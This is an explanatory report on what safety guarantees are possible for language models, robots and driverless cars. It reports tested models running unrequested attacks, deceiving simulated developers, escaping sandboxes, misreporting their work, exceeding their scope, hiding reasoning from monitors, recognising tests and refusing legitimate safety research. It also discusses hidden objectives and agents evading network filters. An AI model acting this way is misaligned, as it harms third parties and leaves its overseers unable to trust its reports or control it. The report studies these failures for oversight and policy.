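For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method produced better results on the hidden questions than the untrained model did. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all the simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. But when the agents had only one set of test questions to work with, the improvement did not carry over to other situations. A law that named a single test would therefore encourage developers to train models that pass that test but behave little better otherwise.

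For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the best human proposal. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even with 85% of the gap closed, a model that originally deceived users in 60% of test cases would still deceive them in 9%.

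Chen and colleagues also ran the agents for a week on two larger models, which improved on all ten faults together. The larger had 72 billion weights, still far fewer than the trillion in Kimi K2. They deliberately chose faults that existing tests could score, so the experiment offers little guidance on faults that no test yet detects.

### Two pictures of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a test in which both models carried out simulated versions of OpenAI staff's coding tasks while monitors looked for misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. In one case Astra used a password-like credential to read workplace messages, and in another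 it altered a script to get round a safeguard. Although Astra's total was lower, monitors flagged it more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

AISI got a very different result when it tested Astra in simulated computer networks before its release. The testers switched off the filters that normally block hacking, gave the model security tasks and watched whether it attacked targets outside those tasks. Astra completed an unrequested attack on other people's software in 29.2% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra's actions included inventing identities to deceive simulated software developers.

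Unclear instructions explain part of this. When AISI told Astra that anything not on a list was out of bounds, full attacks became much less common, though they did not stop. Astra also often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and sometimes treated that as approval. But it had not always misunderstood. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra often recognised the limits of the task in its written reasoning and then went beyond them.

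The public product has filters, and few of its users set such tasks, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often it would attack someone. The figure counts completed attacks, so some of the rise since GPT-5.6 Sol may reflect greater skill. AISI warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

Both accounts can be accurate, because attacking someone seldom helps a model complete an ordinary coding task but may help it complete a hard security task. The average failure rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Suppose that one task in a thousand resembled AISI's and the rest resembled OpenAI's coding work. If the failure rates stayed the same, the AISI-like tasks would account for about a third of all serious failures. A developer that left such tasks out of its tests would miss those failures.

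Earlier AISI tests had found less to worry about. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases. However, two of Anthropic's models frequently refused to help with the research. These refusals are safer than sabotage, but they show that training models to be cautious can also make them refuse legitimate and useful work.

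In Anthropic's latest tests, its newest model was far less prone to a known fault, escaping the sandbox meant to isolate it from other systems. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 problems in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the problems could be solved only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases and Mythos 5.1 did so in 21%. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, the rate was 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). However, suspicion of being in a test appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of Anthropic's other recent models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

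Anthropic has reason to be careful about such results. After its models broke into real systems during tests earlier in the year, it admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It found no single root cause, but it did find that biased reasoning had declined in successive models, which it tentatively attributes to changes in their training. It has since added tests for the behaviours that its checks missed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

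### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model deceived people more than its predecessor did in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

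The same model had become better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

A simple calculation shows how training can produce this conflict. Suppose a model earns 10 points for finishing a task and loses 50 when caught going beyond the permitted scope, but the grader catches only one violation in ten. The model then loses 5 points per violation on average, so training rewards it for breaking the rule whenever it cannot finish the task otherwise. A penalty above 100 points would reverse this, but might also teach the model to give up whenever the limits were unclear. Better detection would help more, provided the model did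 not learn to hide violations from the grader.

OpenAI kept the base model for later versions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to look for the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. By then, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it had resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, this time without internet access.

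According to OpenAI's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Honest reporting was also one of GPT-6.1's weaknesses, so the later work may have reduced the problem without removing it.

The episode shows that a developer can find serious faults before release and act on them. Jain described the decision as a trade-off, so it does not reveal what failure rate OpenAI would accept. The day after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that during research it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and relied heavily on security and sandboxes.

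### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it can help investigators tell a mistake from deliberate misconduct. If an agent enters a forbidden machine after writing that it has permission, the developer needs to find out what caused the error. Clearer instructions may not be enough if the agent wrote that the machine was off limits and entered anyway.

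A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only if it includes what led to the action, and it may be getting less reliable. OpenAI tested whether its models could alter their written reasoning on request. In passages of roughly 750 to 1,250 tokens (fragments of words), GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%, according to Financial Express. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that monitors were reading its reasoning. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

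OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when researchers instructed it to. This does not show that Astra tends to do so without instruction, and OpenAI saw no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text. But a developer that wants to guarantee safe behaviour has to consider what a model could do if training had given it a reason to hide something. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring.

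If developers try to correct the problem by penalising suspicious reasoning in training, the model may learn to disguise its plans, as the programming model described in the *Singapore Consensus* did. A developer that wants to use written reasoning as evidence may therefore have to avoid training the model to make that reasoning look good.

### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, may reveal things that the model does not write down, and Anthropic now uses it in its assessments. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each test transcript, and a judge model scores the signs of a particular internal state from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence connects the state to something the tested model chose to do.

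*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 for treating the situation as a test, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. If the scores are right, training has not fully produced this behaviour.

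As cheema points out, these figures don't show how much the model's behaviour changes, or in which direction. Researchers could investigate by suppressing the internal signs of suspicion and repeating the test. If the rate of sandbox escapes then rose from 3% to 6%, the original figure would look too optimistic. If the rate stayed at 3%, the developer could have more confidence in the original figure. The experiment would not be conclusive, because suppressing a pattern may disturb other parts of the model, and the tools may not have found every pattern that matters.

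Interpretability tools can also provide evidence against a developer's safety claims more easily than they can prove them. Finding a representation of a plan to deceive would be strong evidence of a problem, but until researchers know how often their tools miss such plans, a search that finds none is only weak evidence of safety.

### Problems that remain open

No theory yet explains which behaviour a model will learn when several fit its training. Developers can train on a wider range of examples and test on new ones, as Chen and colleagues did, but people design those tests with some idea of what to look for. A model that behaved well with a search engine may have different incentives when it controls a bank account.

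A model might also have an objective that it conceals because revealing it would lead to more training. No one has shown that a released model has a lasting hidden objective of this kind, but a model that had one would still behave well in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments in deliberately producing misalignment, details of the training process, and tests of the models concerned.

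The combined strength of these arguments depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. If each had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all four would be wrong in only one case in 625. If they all relied on tests that a model could recognise, that chance might stay close to one in five. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations of its argument, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.

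Models are harder to supervise when people cannot judge their work. A rater who can check a short recipe cannot check a million lines of code or a new theory in biology, and will tend to reward whatever looks right. Researchers call the search for a solution "scalable oversight", and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) links it to the question of what to do once models are smarter than the people overseeing them. One idea is to use AI systems to find faults in each other's work. But researchers can only test whether this succeeds on problems whose answers they can establish in some other way, and these may not resemble the problems they need help with. Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing faults with objective tests.

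### What results would support a number?

A developer would need to show that the failure rate it measures before release still holds afterwards. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes its simulation of coding tasks as a way to forecast misbehaviour. If it published such forecasts before several consecutive releases, and independent monitors later found similar rates, a regulator would have reason to trust the next forecast. The developer might then be able to promise that a particular version with particular tools would commit fewer than one serious violation per 10,000 coding tasks. The promise would not cover security work or advice on biology, which would need their own forecasts.

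Where users may be hostile, a developer would also have to give the number for a stated level of attacker effort. Independent teams could attack a model for an hour, a week and a month, and record how often they succeed. If their success rate stopped rising well before the month ended, this would be practical evidence that the model does not behave as Wolf's theorem predicts, at least for attackers like them. If it kept rising, the developer could honestly give a figure only for attacks of limited effort.

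Hidden objectives would be the hardest to include. One team could train some models to have a hidden objective and challenge auditors to pick them out, much as *Affirmative safety* proposed. Even if the auditors caught all of 100 such models, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, and deliberately planted objectives may be easier to find than accidental ones. To estimate the probability that a released model has a hidden objective, a regulator would also need to know how often ordinary training produces one, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

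## What can be guaranteed for robots, vehicles and other AI systems?

Developers can give much stronger guarantees for a warehouse robot than for a language model. Nobody can yet put a number on the chance that a language model has a hidden objective. With the robot, developers can measure where it is, list the movements it can make, predict the effect of each over the next second, and state exactly what counts as a violation. A laser scanner can detect when it has come too close to someone. Guarantees weaken as a system takes on more kinds of work. A manufacturer might be able to guarantee that a household robot will not drive into anyone, but not that it will never serve a guest something they are allergic to.

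### Keeping a robot a metre from a person

Suppose a delivery robot must stay at least one metre away from people. Engineers could use constrained reinforcement learning, a control barrier function or a shield.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can, such as a point for each delivery. In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer also keeps a second score, such as 1 for each delivery on which the robot comes within a metre of someone, and trains the robot to keep the average of that score within a limit. A common method multiplies the second score by a weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and raises the weight whenever the average is over the limit. If the limit is 0.01, a robot that makes 1,000 deliveries a day may still come too close on ten of them. If one delivery in 200 takes the robot past someone in a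 wheelchair, the robot could come too close on every one of those deliveries and still meet the limit.

A control barrier function keeps the robot inside a set of safe positions. Let h be the distance to the person minus one metre, so that the robot is safe as long as h is not negative. The function works as a barrier if, in every safe position, the robot has some movement available for which

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

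where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. At exactly one metre, the right-hand side is zero, so the robot must not get any closer. Further away it may approach, but more and more slowly. If α is 0.5 per second and the person is standing still, the robot may approach at 2 metres per second from 5 metres away, at 0.5 from 2 metres away, and not at all from 1 metre away. A robot that starts in a safe position and always obeys the condition will stay safe, whatever neural network is choosing its route.

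That proof assumes that the person stands still. If people may walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that industrial safety standards commonly assume, the robot must stop when they are 4.2 metres away and be backing away at 1.1 metres per second by the time they are 2 metres away. A robot with a wall behind it can't do this, so the guarantee fails. Industrial standards avoid this problem by requiring only that the robot stop before a person can reach it. Engineers can guarantee this because it concerns only the robot's own movement, whereas the distance between the robot and the person also depends on the person. They still have to allow for braking time and sensor errors.

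A shield is a program that checks each action just before the robot carries it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. Suppose the robot moves in steps of half a metre and is 1.3 metres from someone who is standing still. Another step forward would leave only 0.8 metres, so the shield makes the robot wait. A good shield also checks several steps ahead, so that the robot doesn't enter a corner from which every later move is unsafe. The barrier condition can serve as the shield's test, and then the two methods give the same guarantee. But the shield guarantees only safety, so a robot that keeps trying to go forward could be made to wait forever and never deliver its parcel.

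### A large model with a small verified module

Many newer robots use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. A vision-language-action model, for example, turns camera images and an instruction such as "go to the red area" into movements. These networks are far too large for today's verifiers.

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, avoid this problem by giving the final decision to a small network. The large model summarises the image and the instruction as a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small network, a safety module with only two layers of 32 units, receives this list along with readings from simple sensors and chooses the movement. In the indoor tests, the readings were 11 laser distance measurements covering the half-circle in front of a wheeled robot.

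The researchers verified only the safety module. They required it to obey rules such as not driving forward when an obstacle is close ahead, for every list of numbers the large model could send. The certificate therefore doesn't depend on whether the large model interprets the scene correctly.

The verifier certified the module for between 78.9% and 99.4% of possible inputs, depending on the task, and took from 23 seconds to about 54 minutes. In certified situations, the robot acts without further checks. In all others, a shield checks the module's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. In simulation, the robots broke the rules in up to 2.7% of trials without the shield and in none with it. Most versions completed only slightly fewer tasks with the shield. But for the version built on a ready-made vision-language-action model, the share of tasks completed fell from 80.1% to 68.2%, although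 the shield changed only about 1% of its movements.

Corsi and colleagues then tried the method on a real robot. The robot hit nothing in 18 runs with the shield and collided in 27.8% of runs without it. It reached its goal in 61.1% of runs either way. Eighteen runs without a collision are encouraging, but that result would not be very surprising even if the true collision rate were 15%.

The certificate is also weaker than a proof covering every case. For the simulated robots, the target was 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified inputs were actually unsafe. That percentage is a share of inputs, not of the robot's time, so a robot that spent most of its day in the unsafe 0.5% could break the rules often, and the shield would not check it there.

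The rules are also simple. Each one relates the sensor readings at one moment to the next movement, so none covers a person who walks into the robot from behind. Bollig notes that networks used for control are particularly hard to verify because their requirements usually involve time. For example, a dangerous reading may have to return to normal soon. The sensors must also be able to detect the danger. Corsi and colleagues give the example of keeping a glass cup away from the edge of a table, where a robot can't recognise the danger from laser distances.

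For dangers like the cup, developers have to rely on the large model itself, and the evidence is less reassuring. In 2025, Borong Zhang and colleagues at Peking University used constrained reinforcement learning to train a vision-language-action model on simulated household tasks. Total safety violations, as the study scored them, fell by about 84% compared with the best earlier method, but many remained. Senyu Fei and colleagues found that modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position could cut such models' success on a standard set of tasks from 95% to below 30%. People can also misuse robots that take orders from a language model. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used prompts to get a commercial robot dog to agree to deliver a bomb.

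### How driverless cars got onto the road

Safety is harder to guarantee for driverless cars than for the delivery robot because other road users behave unpredictably at high speed. No regulator has required proof that driverless cars will not crash.

When Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began carrying paying passengers without a driver, US federal standards included no test of how well its software drove. American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards for things like brakes and lights, and the government can order a recall if it later finds a defect. Since 2021, it has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. California also required permits, for which a company had to state where and in what conditions its cars would drive, test them on public roads, and certify that it was satisfied they were safe.

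European rules require more evidence before approval. Under a 2022 EU regulation, authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management and test the vehicle. Its indicative limit is one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that would be one death per 300 million miles, compared with roughly one per 80 million miles on American roads. Nobody could drive 300 million miles in testing before launch, a difficulty that also affects tests of language models. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead aims for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

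### What the driving record shows

In a peer-reviewed study published in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for Waymo, examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the cars with human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where in each city Waymo operated. Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%.

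The interval is wide because such crashes are rare. If human drivers would have had 13 in that distance and the driverless cars had two, the reduction would be 85%, but the cars could easily have had two more or two fewer by chance. Waymo reports a 91% reduction over 127 million miles, up to September 2025. Neither figure is enough to tell whether the cars cause fewer deaths, which are even rarer. The figures also don't apply to other companies' cars, or to roads and weather that Waymo had avoided.

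A car can have a low average crash rate and still break traffic rules. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some after Waymo had updated its software to prevent this. Waymo recalled the software that December. The cars had a much better crash record than human drivers, but they had repeatedly broken a rule that a legislator might treat as a red line.

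### Why regulators did not demand proof

Regulators can compare a driverless car with the human driver it replaces. Governments license teenagers to drive after a short test, and about 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, so a driverless car needs a good crash record, but not a perfect one, to be better than a human driver.

The harm from one mistake is also limited, and insurers know how to price it. Companies could start with a few cars on well-mapped streets, with a person behind the wheel, and expand as the evidence improved. Crashes are hard to hide, so regulators could learn from failures and intervene. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

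This approach still let companies test their cars on people who had not agreed to it, including the pedestrian in San Francisco. Regulators accepted that risk because they expected any failures to be few, visible and local. An AI agent that broke into thousands of computers in an afternoon would meet none of those expectations.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Engineers can make an AI agent's safe behaviour easier to guarantee by giving it narrow expertise, few possible actions or a short planning horizon. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists these options but also proposes a more ambitious one called Scientist AI, a broadly capable system that has no goals. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities without acting on the world. It could help human scientists, support research into safer AI, and serve as a guardrail that estimates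 the harm from actions that AI agents propose.

The core of the system is a predictor, which takes a question and some background and returns a probability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways its training would differ from a language model's.

One difference is in the data. If a web page claims that a herb cures cancer, the developers would record which source made the claim and when. The predictor has to explain why the source made the claim, and one possible explanation is that the claim is true. It should therefore learn that people lie, flatter and fear death without learning to do the same, whereas an ordinary language model learns to produce similar text.

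The other difference is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Suppose it predicts that a bank will fail, and customers hear this and withdraw their money, so the bank fails. If the developers rewarded the predictor for being right, they would be teaching it to make its own predictions come true. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of past data. Its developers could add the bank's failure to the data for a later version, but only as one more event to explain.

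A guardrail would then use the predictor to compare the odds of a specified harm with and without the system's answer, and would withhold any answer that raised the odds by more than a set factor. Small increases could still compound. If 1,000 answers each raised the odds by 1%, the odds could grow about 20,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and separately assume that the total increase stays within a limit.

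### The safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues' main theorem puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even with the guardrail in place. They sort all possible predictors into bands by how well they score in training. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

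The mathematics is simple and correct, so the question is whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences, and that R should be tiny because serious harm would need many wrong answers that all fit together. In their example, the guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users would require it to miss 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

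They call this figure illustrative. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the argument that R is small depends on something like it. A predictor that wrongly treated flattery as harmless might miss all 10,000 messages because of that one error, and then the share could be close to 1% after all. Researchers also can't simply measure R. Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed directly in practice, and that experiments could show that R is too large but could not by themselves certify that it is small. Untrained networks almost never predict well, so researchers would struggle even to find a sample of accurate ones to examine.

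The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, or honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the system, describes the argument as "not an absolute guarantee" in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). A regulator could treat the argument as the outline of a safety case, with most of the evidence still to come.

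### What LawZero has built

LawZero has not yet demonstrated a working Scientist AI. LawZero's *Research* lists papers on the theory and on related experiments, such as tests of whether language models can detect interference with their own activations. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the step that labels claims by source, but gives no finished method for meeting them.

The organisation had about 40 staff in July 2026 and had not decided what its final product would be, according to Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Its immediate goal was a guardrail that other companies could attach to their models. Since then it has gained a good deal of money. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments are providing 300 million Canadian dollars, partly for computing. LawZero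 plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A short program could turn a perfectly honest predictor into an agent. The program queries the predictor for which of several actions is most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action, feeds the result back to the predictor and repeats the process. The combined system pursues the goal as persistently as any other agent, even though the predictor has no goals of its own. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* itself lists this sort of surrounding software among the ways to give a system goals.

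A person could also do the program's job. The essay *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* points out that if someone asked how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an AI agent to work on it. The guardrail could withhold that answer if the predictor expected harm, but the predictor would have to foresee what the new agent would do, and the developers would need to have specified that kind of harm in advance.

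Bengio accepts that people will want agents, so his design puts any goals in separate code that auditors can read, and the guardrail checks each action. This is an advantage over a model whose goals, if it has any, lie somewhere in its weights. But a user could still write different code and leave out the guardrail, so LawZero or a regulator would have to control who can use the predictor directly. According to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, Bengio now believes that the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. The 2026 theorem does not cover agents built on the predictor, and LawZero describes such agents as current research.

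### Features that general-purpose agents would need

An agent that manages a company's computers has some of the features that make the delivery robot's safety easy to guarantee. A small program can allow or refuse each of the agent's connections, as a shield does with the robot's movements. But developers would also need to predict what each action will do. Deleting a file may be harmless or disastrous depending on whether there is a backup, and the agent may not know if there is one.

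The agent would also need something safe to do when in doubt. The delivery robot can usually wait. A car can't stop safely in the fast lane of a motorway, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave a hospital without its records. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice for their guardrail, and say that other cases would need separate analysis.

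If developers could not supply these features, a regulator might still accept an agent on its record, as regulators did with driverless cars. The regulator could compare the agent with human staff doing the same work, provided that failures were discovered quickly and no single failure could do too much damage. That might be reasonable for an agent that books travel or processes invoices. It would be much less reasonable for one that advises on growing viruses, because the harm might appear months later in someone else's laboratory and a single failure could cause a pandemic.

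## What can testing and safety cases show before release?

A new agent has no record of public use, so a regulator deciding whether to allow it has to rely mostly on the developer's tests. If the agent breaks no rules in those tests, statisticians can calculate an upper limit on how often it would break one. But the limit is only meaningful if the tests are a fair sample of what the agent will meet after release, and for a frontier model they usually aren't. The developer then has to argue that the tests are informative anyway, and sets out that argument in a safety case so that other people can challenge it.

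### Three million clean trials

Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability p in each task, independently of the other tasks. The chance that it completes n tasks without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Three million clean trials support a rate below one violation in a million tasks. If people give the agent a billion tasks a day, that rate still allows up to 1,000 violations. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot show this. To support a promise of less than one violation a day, the developer would need three billion clean trials.

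A single violation during testing raises the upper limit on the violation rate to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need 4.7 million trials instead of three million. The developer could retrain the model to remove the fault, but retraining may introduce new faults, so strictly the count of trials must restart. A regulator should also ask how many versions the developer tried. If twenty versions each had a violation rate of one in a million, on average one of them would complete three million trials without a violation by luck.

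Small risks also add up over a long task. An agent that avoids violations in 99.99% of its actions has only about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 actions without one. To raise that chance to 99%, it would need to average about one violation per million actions. A developer could support the 99.99% figure with 30,000 actions without a violation, but that covers only three tasks of 10,000 actions each.

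### Aircraft software and driverless cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. To see one failure, testers would wait an average of over a million years if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

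Engineers usually fix faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether the trend of improvement could replace some of the testing. In one experimental program, repairs had reduced the failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that science can justify only "relatively modest" claims about software reliability.

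In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles of testing driverless cars would need. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company's cars would have to drive roughly 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

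Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If each task takes ten minutes, 10,000 copies can finish three million tasks in about 50 hours. Checking the results is harder. If a person needed ten minutes per task, checking them all would take 250 people about a year. Developers therefore use other models to check the results, but these models also make mistakes. If the checker misses half the violations, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

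### When tests differ from use

The formula applies to tasks like those in the test. Suppose 1% of an agent's work involves other companies' computers, and the developer tests it on three million tasks in the same proportions as real use. Only 30,000 of the tests will cover that kind of work, so a clean record on them supports a limit of one in 10,000, a hundred times weaker than the overall figure.

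A developer may also leave a kind of task out of its tests altogether. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that entered limited use inside the company. Staff then saw new kinds of failure that the tests had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access. It built new tests from these incidents and reports that improving the model's results on them also made its behaviour safer in real use. OpenAI recommends that tests match the length of real tasks as well as their mix.

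A regulator could apply this lesson by requiring a limited release, in which the agent performs its first few million real tasks under close observation. These tasks would be a much better sample than invented ones. But, as with driverless cars, the people affected would be part of the test. That is acceptable if the worst likely outcome is a wrongly cancelled order, but not if it is an epidemic.

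### Failures that come together

Trials must also be independent. If a developer tests an agent on 1,000 small variations of each of 3,000 scenarios, it runs three million tests. But when the agent treats all the variations of a scenario alike, only 3,000 of those tests count as independent trials, and the limit is one in 1,000.

Independence matters even more when developers rely on several safeguards. Butler and Finelli discuss having separate teams write three versions of a program, with a majority vote deciding each output. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Engineers could then claim extreme reliability after modest testing.

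Separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Modest testing may not reveal this. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent, but they do so once in ten million. Even a 100-year test would probably not show a joint failure. AI models trained on similar data have the same problem.

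Every copy of a released model has the same weights, so an average of one violation per million tasks could mean none for months and then thousands in an afternoon, once someone publishes a prompt that causes them. Attackers also choose their inputs. If one prompt in ten million defeats a model, three million random trials will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. The 3/n formula does not account for this. Red-teaming is more relevant, though a red team that finds nothing has shown only that its methods failed in the time it had.

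### Evaluation awareness

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. This is called evaluation awareness, and it can increase during training. In one OpenAI training run, the measured rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. As noted earlier, the more recent figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 was 43% of audit transcripts. The two developers' figures were measured differently, so comparing them does not show how much awareness has grown across the industry.

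A rate of 20.6% could be a minor problem or a very serious one, depending on which tests the model recognises. If it recognises a fifth of its tests more or less at random, and always behaves well in those, the measured violation rate will be about a fifth too low, which a tester can easily correct for. But if it recognises exactly those tests in which it would otherwise misbehave, the measured rate will be zero whatever the true rate is. This is a real possibility, because testers have to stage the temptation to do something serious, for example by leaving a password in a file, and that is harder to make realistic than an ordinary coding job.

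OpenAI says developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A threshold would be useful if the measurement were reliable, but a developer could meet it by training the model to stop mentioning tests that it might still recognise. Testers could partly avoid this problem by replaying real users' tasks, with permission, so that the model has few clues that it is being tested. This works better for routine work than for rare and dangerous situations, because developers have few real records of those.

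### How to build a safety case

A developer that knows about these weaknesses can try to address them in a safety case. Anthropic, which published sketches of safety cases in 2024, thought a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety was probably infeasible. It wanted a safety case to be a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

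Suppose a developer wants to release an agent that updates software on its customers' servers. The developer claims that this version, with a fixed set of tools, will break into other people's computers in fewer than one in a million tasks over the next six months.

It argues that a break-in can happen only if the agent attempts one and a filter on its network connection fails to block it. If the agent makes an attempt in at most one task in 10,000, and the filter misses at most one attempt in 100, at most one task in a million will result in a break-in.

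The developer submits as evidence 30,000 tasks in which the agent attempted no break-in, and 300 staged attempts, all of which the filter blocked. By the 3/n formula, these results support the two figures, each with 95% confidence. The argument reduces the testing needed from three million trials to 30,300, which is why developers find safety cases attractive.

A reviewer would then object that the two failures may not be independent, because an agent determined to reach another machine may look for exactly the routes that the filter doesn't cover. If the filter failed every time the agent made an attempt, break-ins could occur in one task in 10,000, a hundred times the claimed rate. The reviewer would also ask whether the agent recognised that it was being tested, and whether the staged attempts resembled the agent's own. The developer could respond by testing the filter against an agent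 trained to get past it, by adding a different kind of barrier, or by claiming only that break-ins occur in no more than one task in 10,000.

### The 2024 proposal for frontier AI

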